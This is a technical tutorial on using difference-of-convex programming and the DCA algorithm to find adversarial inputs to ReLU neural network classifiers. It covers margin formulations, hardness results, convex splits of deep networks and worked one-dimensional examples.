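# Difference-of-convex programming for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks

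## Adversarial search as a non-convex minimisation

An adversarial input is one that a neural network misclassifies even though it lies close to an input the network classifies correctly. For an image classifier, it might be a scanned digit in which every pixel is slightly lighter or darker, and which the network now labels as a different digit. Finding such an input is an optimisation problem whose goal is to minimise the score of the right class, relative to that of a wrong class, within a small region around the original input. Difference-of-convex (DC) programming is a family of methods for such problems. It writes a function that is hard to minimise as one convex function minus another and solves a sequence of easier problems instead.

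### The classifier, the ball and the margin

The classifiers here are ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a bias, and applies ReLU(a) = max(0, a) to the result a. Layer i computes z_i = ReLU(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases, and z_0 is the input x. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score f_j(x) for each class j, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A neuron is active when a is positive and inactive when a is negative. As long as no neuron changes state, every score is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the graph of each score consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

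The perturbation ball is the set of inputs x within a chosen distance ε of the original input x₀. The distance is usually the largest change in any single coordinate (the l∞ norm), which makes the ball a box in which every coordinate of x lies within ε of the same coordinate of x₀. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expresses this box as linear inequalities and, for images, also requires each pixel to stay between 0 and 1.

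The margin compares two classes: m(x) = f_true(x) − f_rival(x). It is positive at a correctly classified input. A negative value means that the rival outscores the true class, so x is adversarial. With these pieces the search takes one of two forms:

- Fixed ball: minimise m(x) over all x in the perturbation ball.
- Minimum distance: minimise the distance from x to x₀ over all x with m(x) ≤ 0.

In the fixed-ball form, the sign of the minimum shows whether an attacker with a given budget can succeed. The distance form finds the smallest budget the attacker needs. *Robustness verification of ReLU networks via quadratic programming* (Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2022) uses the distance form and allows a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie between the two classes. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver that can determine whether any given ball contains an adversarial input can also find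 the minimum distance, by binary search on ε.

A classifier with K classes has K − 1 incorrect classes for each input, and each has its own margin and its own minimisation problem. For ten digits, that makes nine problems per image. They can be solved separately, because the network is vulnerable within the ball exactly when at least one of the nine minima is negative. The smallest minimum is the worst case. In the distance form, the answer is the nearest of the nine solutions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs. The contest's rules encode robustness in the same way, as an "or" over all the other classes. Tjeng and colleagues reduce the number of problems by discarding a class as soon as bounds on the scores prove that it cannot come first anywhere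 in the ball.

A one-dimensional example shows both forms at work. Take an original input x₀ = 0, a ball of radius ε = 1, and the margin

m(x) = 1 − 1.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8), for x between −1 and 1.

This network has three hidden neurons. At x = 0 the margin is 1, so the network classifies the original input correctly. To the left, the margin falls to 0.5 at x = −1. To the right, it falls more steeply, passing zero at x = 2/3 and reaching −0.2 at x = 0.8, then rises to 0.3 at x = 1. The solution of the fixed-ball form is x = 0.8, where the rival class leads by the most. The solution of the distance form is x = 2/3, where the two scores tie. Every input between x = 2/3 and x = 0.88 is adversarial.

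### Convexity, subgradients and misleading minima

A function of one variable is convex when the line segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Functions whose graphs are bowls, Vs or straight lines are convex. In symbols, g is convex if g((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)g(x) + t g(y) for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1. The same inequality defines convexity for functions whose inputs have thousands of coordinates.

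Convexity makes minimisation easy because every local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose a search has stopped at x, but another point y in the ball has a lower value. The straight line between these two points on the graph slopes downwards from x to y, and the graph lies on or below that line, so any small step from x towards y lowers the function. The step stays inside the ball because the ball is also convex. Therefore, if no small step within the ball lowers the function from its value at x, no point in the ball has a lower value.

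A convex function can have kinks, where it has no derivative, and subgradients are used instead. A subgradient of g at a point x̄ is a number s for which g(x) ≥ g(x̄) + s(x − x̄) at every x. It is the slope of a line that touches the graph at x̄ and stays on or below it everywhere. ReLU's only subgradient is 0 at a negative point and 1 at a positive point. At the kink, every number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient. If 0 is a subgradient at x̄, the touching line is horizontal, so x̄ is a global minimum. When x has many coordinates, s is a vector and the product is an inner product.

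A single ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of ReLUs with positive coefficients. A ReLU with a negative coefficient is concave. A trained network has weights of both signs, and the margin also subtracts one score from another, so the margin is generally not convex. In the example, the coefficients −1.5 and −0.5 produce a peak at x = 0, where the margin is 1. The straight line between the graph's points at x = −1 and x = 0.8 has a height of only about 0.11 at x = 0, whereas a convex function would lie on or below that line.

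A search that starts at x = −0.1 and always moves downhill goes left and stops at x = −1, where the margin is 0.5, without finding an adversarial input. The same search started at x = 0.1 reaches x = 0.8 and finds one. This non-convexity is in the objective in the fixed-ball form, whereas the distance form has a convex objective and a non-convex constraint, m(x) ≤ 0.

### How hard the problem is

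Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces an output in a given region, when linear inequalities describe both regions. Fixed-ball search against one rival is a case of this problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and none exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

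Their argument encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output is the sum of the clause values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. A fast method for finding an input with that output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

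Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired two gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues needed to force each real-valued input close to 0 or 1, and tried to do so by requiring ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, for a small δ. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed, so the condition doesn't force inputs close to 0 or 1. The second gap concerned membership in NP. An input can serve as a short proof only if someone shows that a suitable input has a short numerical description. Sälzer and Lange used the states of the neurons as the proof instead. Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, all the conditions are linear, and linear programming can check them in polynomial time.

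The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of neuron states, which can reach 2^n for n ReLUs. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have 300 ReLUs each, which in theory allows about 10^90 combinations. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is still NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

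Approximating the minimum is also hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network over all inputs is NP-hard for any multiplicative factor, and minimising m is the same as maximising −m. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a result for boxes, the usual shape of the perturbation ball. It converts a 3-SAT formula with c clauses into a network with one hidden layer. The network's maximum over the box is c/3 if some assignment satisfies every clause, and at most nine tenths of c/3 if every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. Even distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard.

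These results all concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every network, but they leave open how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs in practice. Soltanalian examined whether the hard cases might depend on weights that line up exactly, by adding Gaussian noise to every weight and bias. Even with this noise, no exact method has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP quickly. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and the proof gives no reason to think so.

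### Local search and complete search

One input in the ball with a negative margin is enough to show that a network is vulnerable, and anyone can check it by running the network once, regardless of how the input was found. Showing that a network is robust requires a proof that covers every input in the ball. Deciding whether a network is robust is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that this problem is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

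When two programs disagree, the contest rules of Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, because a violation can be demonstrated. The organisers run the network on the submitted input, which must satisfy the input constraints exactly. Rounding makes this check imperfect. If the resulting scores miss the required inequality by no more than 10⁻⁴, the program keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the input as refuting another program's proof of robustness.

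A local search starts from some input and improves it step by step, using only information about the margin near the current point. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, is a local search that steps against the gradient of the margin and then returns to the ball. The difference-of-convex algorithm (DCA), which minimises a convex upper bound on the margin at each step, is another. Either method can prove that an adversarial input exists by finding one, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists, as the start at x = −0.1 showed. Adversarial inputs may lie in a part of the ball that the search never reached. Failed attacks have misled people in practice. Tjeng and colleagues recall several defences that looked sound when published because they had withstood the known attacks, but new attacks later defeated them.

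Given enough time, a complete search either finds an adversarial input or proves that the ball contains none. One such method is mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU's state by a variable equal to 0 or 1. With a time limit, as Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete method leaves some inputs undecided. Incomplete verifiers replace the set of scores reachable from the ball with a larger, simpler set. If no rival class has the highest score anywhere in the larger set, the network is robust on the ball. If a rival does have the highest score at some point in that set, the point may not correspond to any real input, so whether the network is robust remains undecided.

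In the distance form, as Kuvshinov and Günnemann describe, any adversarial input gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, and any verified ball gives a lower bound. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, combines the two approaches. It uses gradient-based search to find good inputs, and it uses certified bounds to discard the parts of the ball that cannot contain a better one. A local method that finds low margins quickly can therefore be worth having even when a complete search is planned.

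### A short history of DC programming

DC programming had local and complete branches long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Pham Dinh and Le Thi (1997), in *Convex Analysis Approach to D. C. Programming*, describe them as two schools. The older one looks for global solutions with tools from combinatorial optimisation, and they trace it to Hoang Tuy's 1964 paper on maximising a convex function over a polyhedron. According to them, even its best algorithms could not handle real problems at full size. The other school uses convex analysis and accepts local solutions. It began with Pham Dinh Tao's 1975 work on computing matrix norms, which J. F. Toland generalised in 1979 into a duality theory that pairs every DC problem with another with the same optimal value.

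DCA came out of the local school. Sun, Liu and Niu (2024), in *Understand the Effectiveness of Shortcuts through the Lens of DCA*, write that Pham Dinh Tao introduced it in 1985 as an extension of the subgradient algorithm. Moeini and Le Thi (2014), in *A DC programming approach for constrained two-dimensional non-guillotine cutting problem*, call that version preliminary and write that Le Thi Hoai An and Pham Dinh Tao developed it extensively from 1994. In their 1997 paper, the two reported that DCA does not guarantee a global solution in general but quite often reached one in their experiments, which included non-convex quadratic programs and multidimensional scaling (placing objects in space so that their distances match given dissimilarities). None of these tasks involved a neural network. The field grew quickly afterwards. A survey by the same pair, cited in *Convergence of a Solution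 Algorithm in Indefinite Quadratic Programming* (2018), covers the thirty years to 2015 and comments on 343 works.

Researchers were late to apply DC programming to adversarial inputs. In *DC-Programming for Neural Network Optimizations*, Awasthi and Mao (2023) formulated adversarial attacks as DC programs, gave an explicit way to split the function, and reported that DCA worked well in experiments. They used the fixed-ball form, with the margin as the objective and a convex set of allowed inputs. Sreekumar and colleagues have since used the same split in optimisation models where a trained network replaces a component that takes a lot of computation.

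## Splitting a ReLU network into two convex functions

Each iteration of a difference-of-convex method works on g and h separately, so it needs the margin written explicitly as the difference of these two convex functions. For a ReLU network, we can construct both functions from the weights alone, one layer at a time.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the margin is a constant plus a weighted sum of ReLUs:

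m(x) = β + Σ_k v_k ReLU(w_k · x + b_k).

Here w_k and b_k are the weights and bias of neuron k, v_k is its weight in the true class's score minus its weight in the rival's score, and β is the difference between the two output biases. Since ReLUs are convex, g can be the sum of β and the terms with positive v_k, and h can be the sum of the terms with negative v_k, with their signs flipped.

The example margin from the previous section, m(x) = 1 − 1.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x) + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8), has one hidden layer and splits into

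g(x) = 1 + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) and h(x) = 1.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

The graph of g is flat up to x = 0.8 and then climbs with slope 4. The graph of h is a lopsided V with its lowest point at x = 0.

| x | g(x) | h(x) | m(x) = g(x) − h(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The adversarial inputs lie where h has already grown large and g has not yet caught up.

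Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, sort neurons in this way for a binary classifier with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Their network produces a single score s, and the attacker tries to maximise the loss log(1 + exp(−ys)). This loss falls as ys rises, so the attacker can minimise ys, which serves as the margin. At every training step, they use this attack to look for the worst perturbation of each example, then update the weights on the perturbed examples.

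### Deeper networks

Sorting by sign stops working at the second hidden layer, because a neuron there receives a mixture of convex and concave terms. For example, the network z = ReLU(1 − 2 ReLU(x)) has one neuron in each of two layers. Its output is 1 for negative x, falls to 0 between x = 0 and x = 0.5, and then stays at 0. The graph bends downwards at 0 and upwards at 0.5, so z is neither convex nor concave.

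An identity gets around this:

ReLU(p − q) = max(p, q) − q.

It holds because ReLU(p − q) is max(p − q, 0), and adding q to both entries raises the maximum by exactly q. If p and q are convex, then max(p, q) is convex too, so the right-hand side is again a difference of convex functions. In the small network, p = 1 and q = 2 ReLU(x), which gives

ReLU(1 − 2 ReLU(x)) = max(1, 2 ReLU(x)) − 2 ReLU(x).

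The right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at x = 0.25 and 2 − 2 = 0 at x = 1, as it should be. The function max(1, 2 ReLU(x)) bends only at 0.5, where z bends upwards, and 2 ReLU(x) bends only at 0, where z bends downwards.

Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong apply the identity at every layer. Sreekumar and colleagues restate their recursion as follows. Separate each weight matrix into W_i = W_i⁺ − W_i⁻, where W_i⁺ keeps the positive entries and W_i⁻ holds the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros everywhere else. Then compute two vectors per layer, G_i and H_i, whose difference is the layer's output z_i. The first layer has G_1 = z_1 and H_1 = 0. For every later layer,

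- P_i = W_i⁺ G_(i−1) + W_i⁻ H_(i−1) + b_i
- H_i = W_i⁻ G_(i−1) + W_i⁺ H_(i−1)
- G_i = max(P_i, H_i), entry by entry.

In the small network, W_2 = −2 and b_2 = 1, so W_2⁺ = 0 and W_2⁻ = 2. The recursion gives P_2 = 1, H_2 = 2 ReLU(x) and G_2 = max(1, 2 ReLU(x)), the same split as before.

The proof that both parts stay convex is by induction and uses two facts. First, a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex, because the inequality that defines convexity still holds after addition and after multiplication by a non-negative number. Second, the pointwise maximum of two convex functions is convex, because between any two points each function lies on or below its own chord, and both chords lie on or below the chord of the maximum.

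In the first layer, G_1 consists of ReLUs of linear functions and H_1 is zero, so both are convex. Suppose that G_(i−1) and H_(i−1) are convex and that their difference is z_(i−1). The matrices W_i⁺ and W_i⁻ have no negative entries, so P_i and H_i are convex, and so is their maximum, G_i. Subtracting H_i from P_i gives (W_i⁺ − W_i⁻)(G_(i−1) − H_(i−1)) + b_i = W_i z_(i−1) + b_i, which is the input to the layer's ReLUs. By the identity, G_i − H_i = ReLU(P_i − H_i) = z_i.

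The weights of the first layer do not need to be separated, because they multiply the input itself and a linear function is convex whatever the signs of its coefficients.

The last step turns the L-th and last hidden layer into a margin. With v and β as before, m(x) = v · z_L + β. Separating v into v⁺ − v⁻ gives

- g = β + v⁺ · G_L + v⁻ · H_L
- h = v⁻ · G_L + v⁺ · H_L.

Similar splits existed before anyone used them for attacks. In *Trusting SVM for Piecewise Linear CNNs*, Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar (2016) write a piecewise linear function as the difference of two maxima of linear functions, a form they credit to Melzer (1986). They prove that compositions of such functions have the same form, and they construct two interleaved networks whose outputs are the convex and concave parts. They aimed to train image classifiers one layer at a time. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) also use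 essentially the recursion above for training in *The Multi-Block DC Function Class*.

In training, the weights are the variables, and a product of weights from different layers is generally not convex in all of them together. The splits of Berrada and Fatemi therefore hold for one layer's weights at a time, with the other layers fixed. An attacker changes only the input, so a single split covers the whole network.

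### A smaller formulation for the solver

Standard convex solvers work with variables and inequalities, so the nested maxima in g have to be rewritten in that form. To minimise max(p, q), one adds a variable t, requires t ≥ p and t ≥ q, and minimises t, which then equals the larger of the two. Applying this directly to the recursion takes one variable for each entry of G_i and another for each entry of H_i, with three constraints per neuron. The first layer needs only one variable and two constraints per neuron, because H_1 = 0. For N hidden neurons, n_1 of them in the first layer, the direct form has 2N − n_1 variables and 3N − n_1 constraints.

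Sreekumar and colleagues reduce the direct form to one continuous variable and two linear inequalities per hidden neuron, or N variables and 2N inequalities for N hidden neurons. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, this reduces 320 variables and 512 constraints to 192 variables and 384 inequalities.

The reduction starts from G_i = z_i + H_i. Substituting this into the recursion eliminates G_i and leaves

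H_i = W_i⁻ z_(i−1) + |W_i| H_(i−1),

where |W_i| = W_i⁺ + W_i⁻ contains the absolute values of the weights. Unrolling this equation layer by layer expresses both parts of the margin through the network's own activations:

- g = β + v⁺ · z_L + S
- h = v⁻ · z_L + S
- S = c_1 · z_1 + … + c_(L−1) · z_(L−1).

The coefficients c_i are non-negative, and one backward pass computes them. The pass starts with ρ_L = |v| and at each layer sets c_(i−1) = (W_i⁻)ᵀ ρ_i and ρ_(i−1) = |W_i|ᵀ ρ_i, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The recursion sorts the last layer's neurons by sign, as in a network with one hidden layer, and then adds the same function S to both groups. Either group may be non-convex on its own, and adding S makes both convex. With a single hidden layer, S is zero.

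In the solver, a free variable u_i takes the place of each activation vector z_i. With u_0 = x, the constraints are

u_i ≥ W_i u_(i−1) + b_i and u_i ≥ 0 for every layer i.

Sreekumar and colleagues prove that g(x) equals the minimum of β + v⁺ · u_L + c_1 · u_1 + … + c_(L−1) · u_(L−1) over all u that satisfy these inequalities. The same holds for h, with v⁻ in place of v⁺ and without β.

This is not obvious, because the inequalities let u_i exceed the true activation, and raising one neuron can lower the bound on a later one. In the small network, the inequalities are u_1 ≥ x, u_1 ≥ 0, u_2 ≥ 1 − 2u_1 and u_2 ≥ 0. At x = 0 the true output is 1, but minimising u_2 alone would give 0, reached by raising u_1 to 0.5. The objective for g is u_2 + 2u_1, since c_1 = 2. Raising u_1 increases the 2u_1 term by at least as much as it lowers u_2, so the minimum is 1, the correct value of g(0). The choice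 u_1 = 0.5, u_2 = 0 also reaches 1. The solver may therefore return values of u that differ from the true activations, but the minimum is always correct.

The general proof follows the earlier induction, with inequalities in place of equations. For any permitted u, set H̃_1 = 0, H̃_i = W_i⁻ u_(i−1) + |W_i| H̃_(i−1) and G̃_i = u_i + H̃_i. If G̃ and H̃ are at least as large as G and H in one layer, then H̃ is at least as large as H in the next, because every coefficient is non-negative. The constraint u_i ≥ 0 gives G̃_i ≥ H̃_i ≥ H_i, and the constraint u_i ≥ W_i u_(i−1) + b_i gives G̃_i ≥ P_i. So G̃_i is at least max(P_i, H_i) = G_i, and the objective is at least g(x) for every permitted u. If every u_i is set to the true activation z_i, one of the two constraints on each neuron holds with equality, and the objective equals g(x).

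This formulation needs no binary variables, whereas an exact encoding of the margin itself would need them because minimising a non-convex function does not push each neuron to its true value. The inequalities are the same for every rival class, so an attacker who tries nine rivals in turn changes only β, v and the c_i. In tests by Sreekumar and colleagues on tasks other than adversarial search, the reduced form usually found good solutions sooner than the direct one.

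### Other activations and layer types

The identity for ReLU is a special case of a rule that Fatemi and colleagues prove for building splits of loss functions. In one dimension it says the following. Let φ be a convex function whose slopes all lie between −c and d, with c and d non-negative, and let p and q be convex. Then

φ(p − q) = [φ(p − q) + cp + dq] − [cp + dq],

and both brackets are convex. To see why, write φ as a maximum of straight lines. A line with slope s turns the first bracket into (s + c)p + (d − s)q plus a constant. Both coefficients are non-negative, so this is convex for each line, and the maximum over all the lines is convex too. The slopes of ReLU run from 0 to 1, so c = 0 and d = 1, and the rule reduces to max(p, q) − q.

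Many activations are not convex, so they must first be split into a difference of two convex functions, σ = σ₁ − σ₂. Maurya and colleagues construct this split by finding the points where the curve changes from convex to concave and extending it from there along a straight line. The table lists several of their splits, where a is the neuron's input. GELU is a times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and SiLU is a / (1 + e^(−a)).

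| Activation σ(a) | σ₁(a) | σ₂(a) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus | σ(a) | 0 |
| ReLU capped at t | max(a, 0) | max(a − t, 0) |
| tanh | tanh a − a if a < 0; a if a ≥ 0 | −a if a < 0; a − tanh a if a ≥ 0 |
| GELU | σ(a) between −√2 and √2; −0.13a − 0.29 to the left; 1.13a − 0.29 to the right | σ₁(a) − σ(a) |
| SiLU | σ(a) between −2.4 and 2.4; −0.10a − 0.44 to the left; 1.10a − 0.44 to the right | σ₁(a) − σ(a) |
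| ELU with α ≥ 1 | α(e^a − 1) if a < 0; αa if a ≥ 0 | 0 if a < 0; (α − 1)a if a ≥ 0 |

Three slopes here differ from those published by Maurya and colleagues, who give 0.13 for the right-hand line of GELU and −0.01 and 1.01 for the two lines of SiLU. Lines with those slopes do not meet the curves at the stated points, so σ₁ would jump there and not be convex. Their ELU row also needs the condition α ≥ 1. For α between 0 and 1, ELU is already convex, and σ₂ can be zero.

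In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with positive v_k adds v_k σ₁ to g and v_k σ₂ to h. A neuron with negative v_k adds |v_k| σ₂ to g and |v_k| σ₁ to h. Maurya and colleagues cover only this one-layer case. All the functions in the table have bounded slopes, so applying the rule of Fatemi and colleagues to σ₁ and σ₂ separately extends the splits to deeper networks. In most cases the parts are curved, so linear inequalities no longer describe them exactly.

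Image classifiers also contain layers other than plain matrix products. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, convert pretrained image networks into two convex streams in order to explain the networks' decisions, and they cover most of the usual components. A convolution is a linear map, so they separate its kernel by sign like any other weight matrix. Average pooling has only positive coefficients and acts on G and H separately. A residual connection adds the corresponding parts. Batch normalisation in a finished network is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which they treat as a special convolution. Max pooling needs an identity of its own, and for a group of neurons with parts G_j and H_j it is

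max_j (G_j − H_j) = max_j (G_j + Σ_(k≠j) H_k) − Σ_k H_k.

Both terms on the right are convex, for the same reasons as before.

### Many splits of the same margin

Adding the same convex function to g and h leaves g − h unchanged, so a margin with one split has infinitely many. For the example margin, 1 + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) + x² and 1.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x) + x² are as valid as the sorted pair. The choice of split affects the search because extra curvature in h shortens DCA's steps.

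Splits also exist beyond neural networks. Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich (2024), in *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions*, call it folklore that every continuous piecewise linear function is a difference of two convex ones, and they describe two general constructions. One of these, hyperplane extension, extends each upward bend in the function across the whole space and adds up the results to form g. Then h is g minus the original function. On the example margin, the only upward bend is at 0.8, where the slope rises by 4, so g = 4 ReLU(x − 0.8). This gives the sorted split, apart from a constant.

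The local-maxima construction writes the function as the minimum of convex functions, one for each linear piece. It sets g to their sum and h to the largest sum that leaves one of them out. Within the ball, the example margin is the smaller of 1 + 0.5x and max(1 − 1.5x, 2.5x − 2.2), and the second function counts twice because it belongs to two pieces. The result is the sorted pair with 2 − 2.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) added to both parts. The added linear terms are harmless, but the ReLU term gives h an unnecessary second kink at 0.8.

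Brandenburg and colleagues define two standards for a good split. A split is reduced if no nonlinear convex function can be subtracted from both parts while keeping both convex. It is minimal if no other split has at most as many linear pieces in each part and fewer in one. For a network with one hidden layer, they prove that sorting neurons by sign gives the only minimal split, up to a linear function added to both parts. This is because g must bend upwards at least as sharply as m wherever m bends upwards, and the sorted g has no other bends. In the example, g and h have two pieces each, while m has three. Neurons that bend along the same hyperplane have to be merged before sorting. If one of them has a positive weight and another a negative one, sorting without merging puts a bend in both parts when a bend in one part is enough.

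The recursion for deeper networks has no such guarantee. For example, the neuron ReLU(−1 − ReLU(x)) is zero for every x, but the recursion splits it into ReLU(x) minus ReLU(x), and both copies enter later layers. If bounds prove that a neuron is inactive throughout the perturbation ball, removing it before the split avoids these extra terms.

Finding the best split is hard in general. Brandenburg and colleagues write that nobody knows a finite procedure that guarantees a minimal split for every piecewise linear function. Tran and Wang solved a two-dimensional case in 2024 and suggested a way to extend their method, but Brandenburg and colleagues found a three-dimensional function on which the extension fails. The problem becomes finite if one fixes where g and h may bend. The possible splits then form a polyhedron, and every minimal split is one of its corners, so checking them all finds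 one, though there may be a great many. Fixing the bends can also exclude the best split, and Brandenburg and colleagues show that this happens with the bends that both general constructions produce. A reduced split is easier to find, since it takes only a linear program over the same polyhedron. For a deep network, even the linear program may be too large to solve, because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

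Fatemi and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Ahmadi and Hall that identifying suitable splits is strongly NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four. The result does not cover ReLU networks, but it suggests that the difficulty is not limited to functions with kinks.

### Growth with depth

All the coefficients in the split are non-negative, so contributions cannot cancel as positive and negative ones partly do at every neuron of an ordinary network. Each layer multiplies H by the absolute weights, through H_i = W_i⁻ z_(i−1) + |W_i| H_(i−1), and G_i = z_i + H_i grows along with H.

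A network with two neurons per layer makes the effect visible. Suppose that the first layer outputs (1, 0), and that every later layer subtracts each neuron's value from the other's and applies ReLU, so that (a, b) becomes (ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a)). The output stays at (1, 0) however many layers follow. The two parts double instead:

| Layer | Network output | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
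| 3 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (4, 4) | (3, 4) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (256, 256) | (255, 256) |

Zimmermann and Loho found that computing a small output as the difference of two huge numbers loses precision in VGG16 and ResNet18, two standard image networks. They therefore use double precision. They also shift both streams by the same amount whenever the values become too large, which changes neither the difference nor the gradients of the two parts. The gradients grow too, so they subtract a multiple of the product of the absolute weight matrices from them. They acknowledge that the result no longer carries the same numerical information as the true gradient. This is acceptable for showing which pixels mattered, but DCA needs a true subgradient of h, because otherwise its linear lower bound could rise above h.

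The reduced formulation of Sreekumar and colleagues also has this growth. Its variables represent ordinary activations, which stay at their usual size, but its coefficients c_i contain the same products of absolute weights. An early layer in a deep network can therefore have a very large coefficient in both g and h, even if its effect on the margin is small. Sreekumar and colleagues leave the recursion's split unchanged and describe tailoring it to the iterative procedure as a natural next step.

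## The difference-of-convex iteration on the margin

DCA uses the split m = g − h to search for adversarial inputs. It replaces h with a linear function that equals h at the current input and never exceeds it elsewhere. The result, g minus a linear function, is convex, so a solver can find the input that minimizes it within the perturbation ball. DCA then moves to that input and repeats the process.

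### One iteration

From an input x_k in the ball, one iteration takes three steps:

1. Compute a subgradient s of h at x_k.
2. Minimise g(x) − s · x over the ball and call the solution x_(k+1).
3. Run the network on x_(k+1). If the margin is negative, the input is adversarial and the search can end. Otherwise, return to step 1 with x_(k+1) as the current input.

The second step minimises an upper bound on the margin. By the definition of a subgradient, h(x) ≥ h(x_k) + s · (x − x_k) for every x. Subtracting both sides from g(x) gives

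m(x) ≤ M_k(x), where M_k(x) = g(x) − h(x_k) − s · (x − x_k).

At x = x_k the last term vanishes, so the bound M_k(x_k) equals the margin m(x_k). M_k differs from g(x) − s · x only by a constant, so both have the same minimisers. The new margin m(x_(k+1)) is at most M_k(x_(k+1)), which is at most M_k(x_k) = m(x_k), so no iteration can raise the margin.

The bound exceeds the margin by h(x) − h(x_k) − s · (x − x_k), which is the error from replacing h with a linear function. The bound is exact wherever h stays linear from x_k, and it becomes loose beyond a bend in h.

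The forward pass in the third step is necessary because M_k is only an upper bound on the margin. If the minimum of M_k is negative, x_(k+1) must be adversarial, but if the minimum is positive, the true margin may still be negative at x_(k+1) or elsewhere in the ball.

In the sorted split of the example margin, g(x) = 1 + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8), and h has slope −0.5 to the left of zero and 1.5 to the right. The table shows the steps of DCA from two starting inputs.

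| x_k | m(x_k) | s | M_k(x) | x_(k+1) | m(x_(k+1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 − 1.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1 − 1.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1 + 0.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 + 0.5x + 4 ReLU(x − 0.8) | −1 | 0.5 |

From x = 0.2, DCA reaches the best adversarial input in the ball in one step. The bound equals the margin for every positive x because h is linear there. From x = −0.2, the bound equals the margin only for negative x. At x = 0.8, this bound is 1.4, although the true margin is −0.2, so DCA moves to x = −1 instead. Further iterations stay at x = −1 because s is −0.5 for every negative x.

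### The subproblem as a linear program

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. A box-shaped ball already fits this form, and the term −s · x is linear as well. That leaves g, which the reduced formulation of Sreekumar and colleagues supplies. The whole subproblem is therefore to minimise

β + v⁺ · u_L + c_1 · u_1 + … + c_(L−1) · u_(L−1) − s · x

over x in the box and all u_i with u_i ≥ W_i u_(i−1) + b_i and u_i ≥ 0, where u_0 = x. For images of 28 × 28 pixels and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the pixels raise the number of variables from 192 to 976.

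In the example, only the third neuron appears in g, so one extra variable u is enough. From x = 0.2, DCA minimises 1 + 4u − 1.5x subject to u ≥ x − 0.8, u ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The allowed region has three corners, at (x, u) = (−1, 0), (0.8, 0) and (1, 0.2), where the objective is 2.5, −0.2 and 0.3. If a linear program has a solution and its allowed region has corners, at least one corner is a solution, so the minimum here is at x = 0.8.

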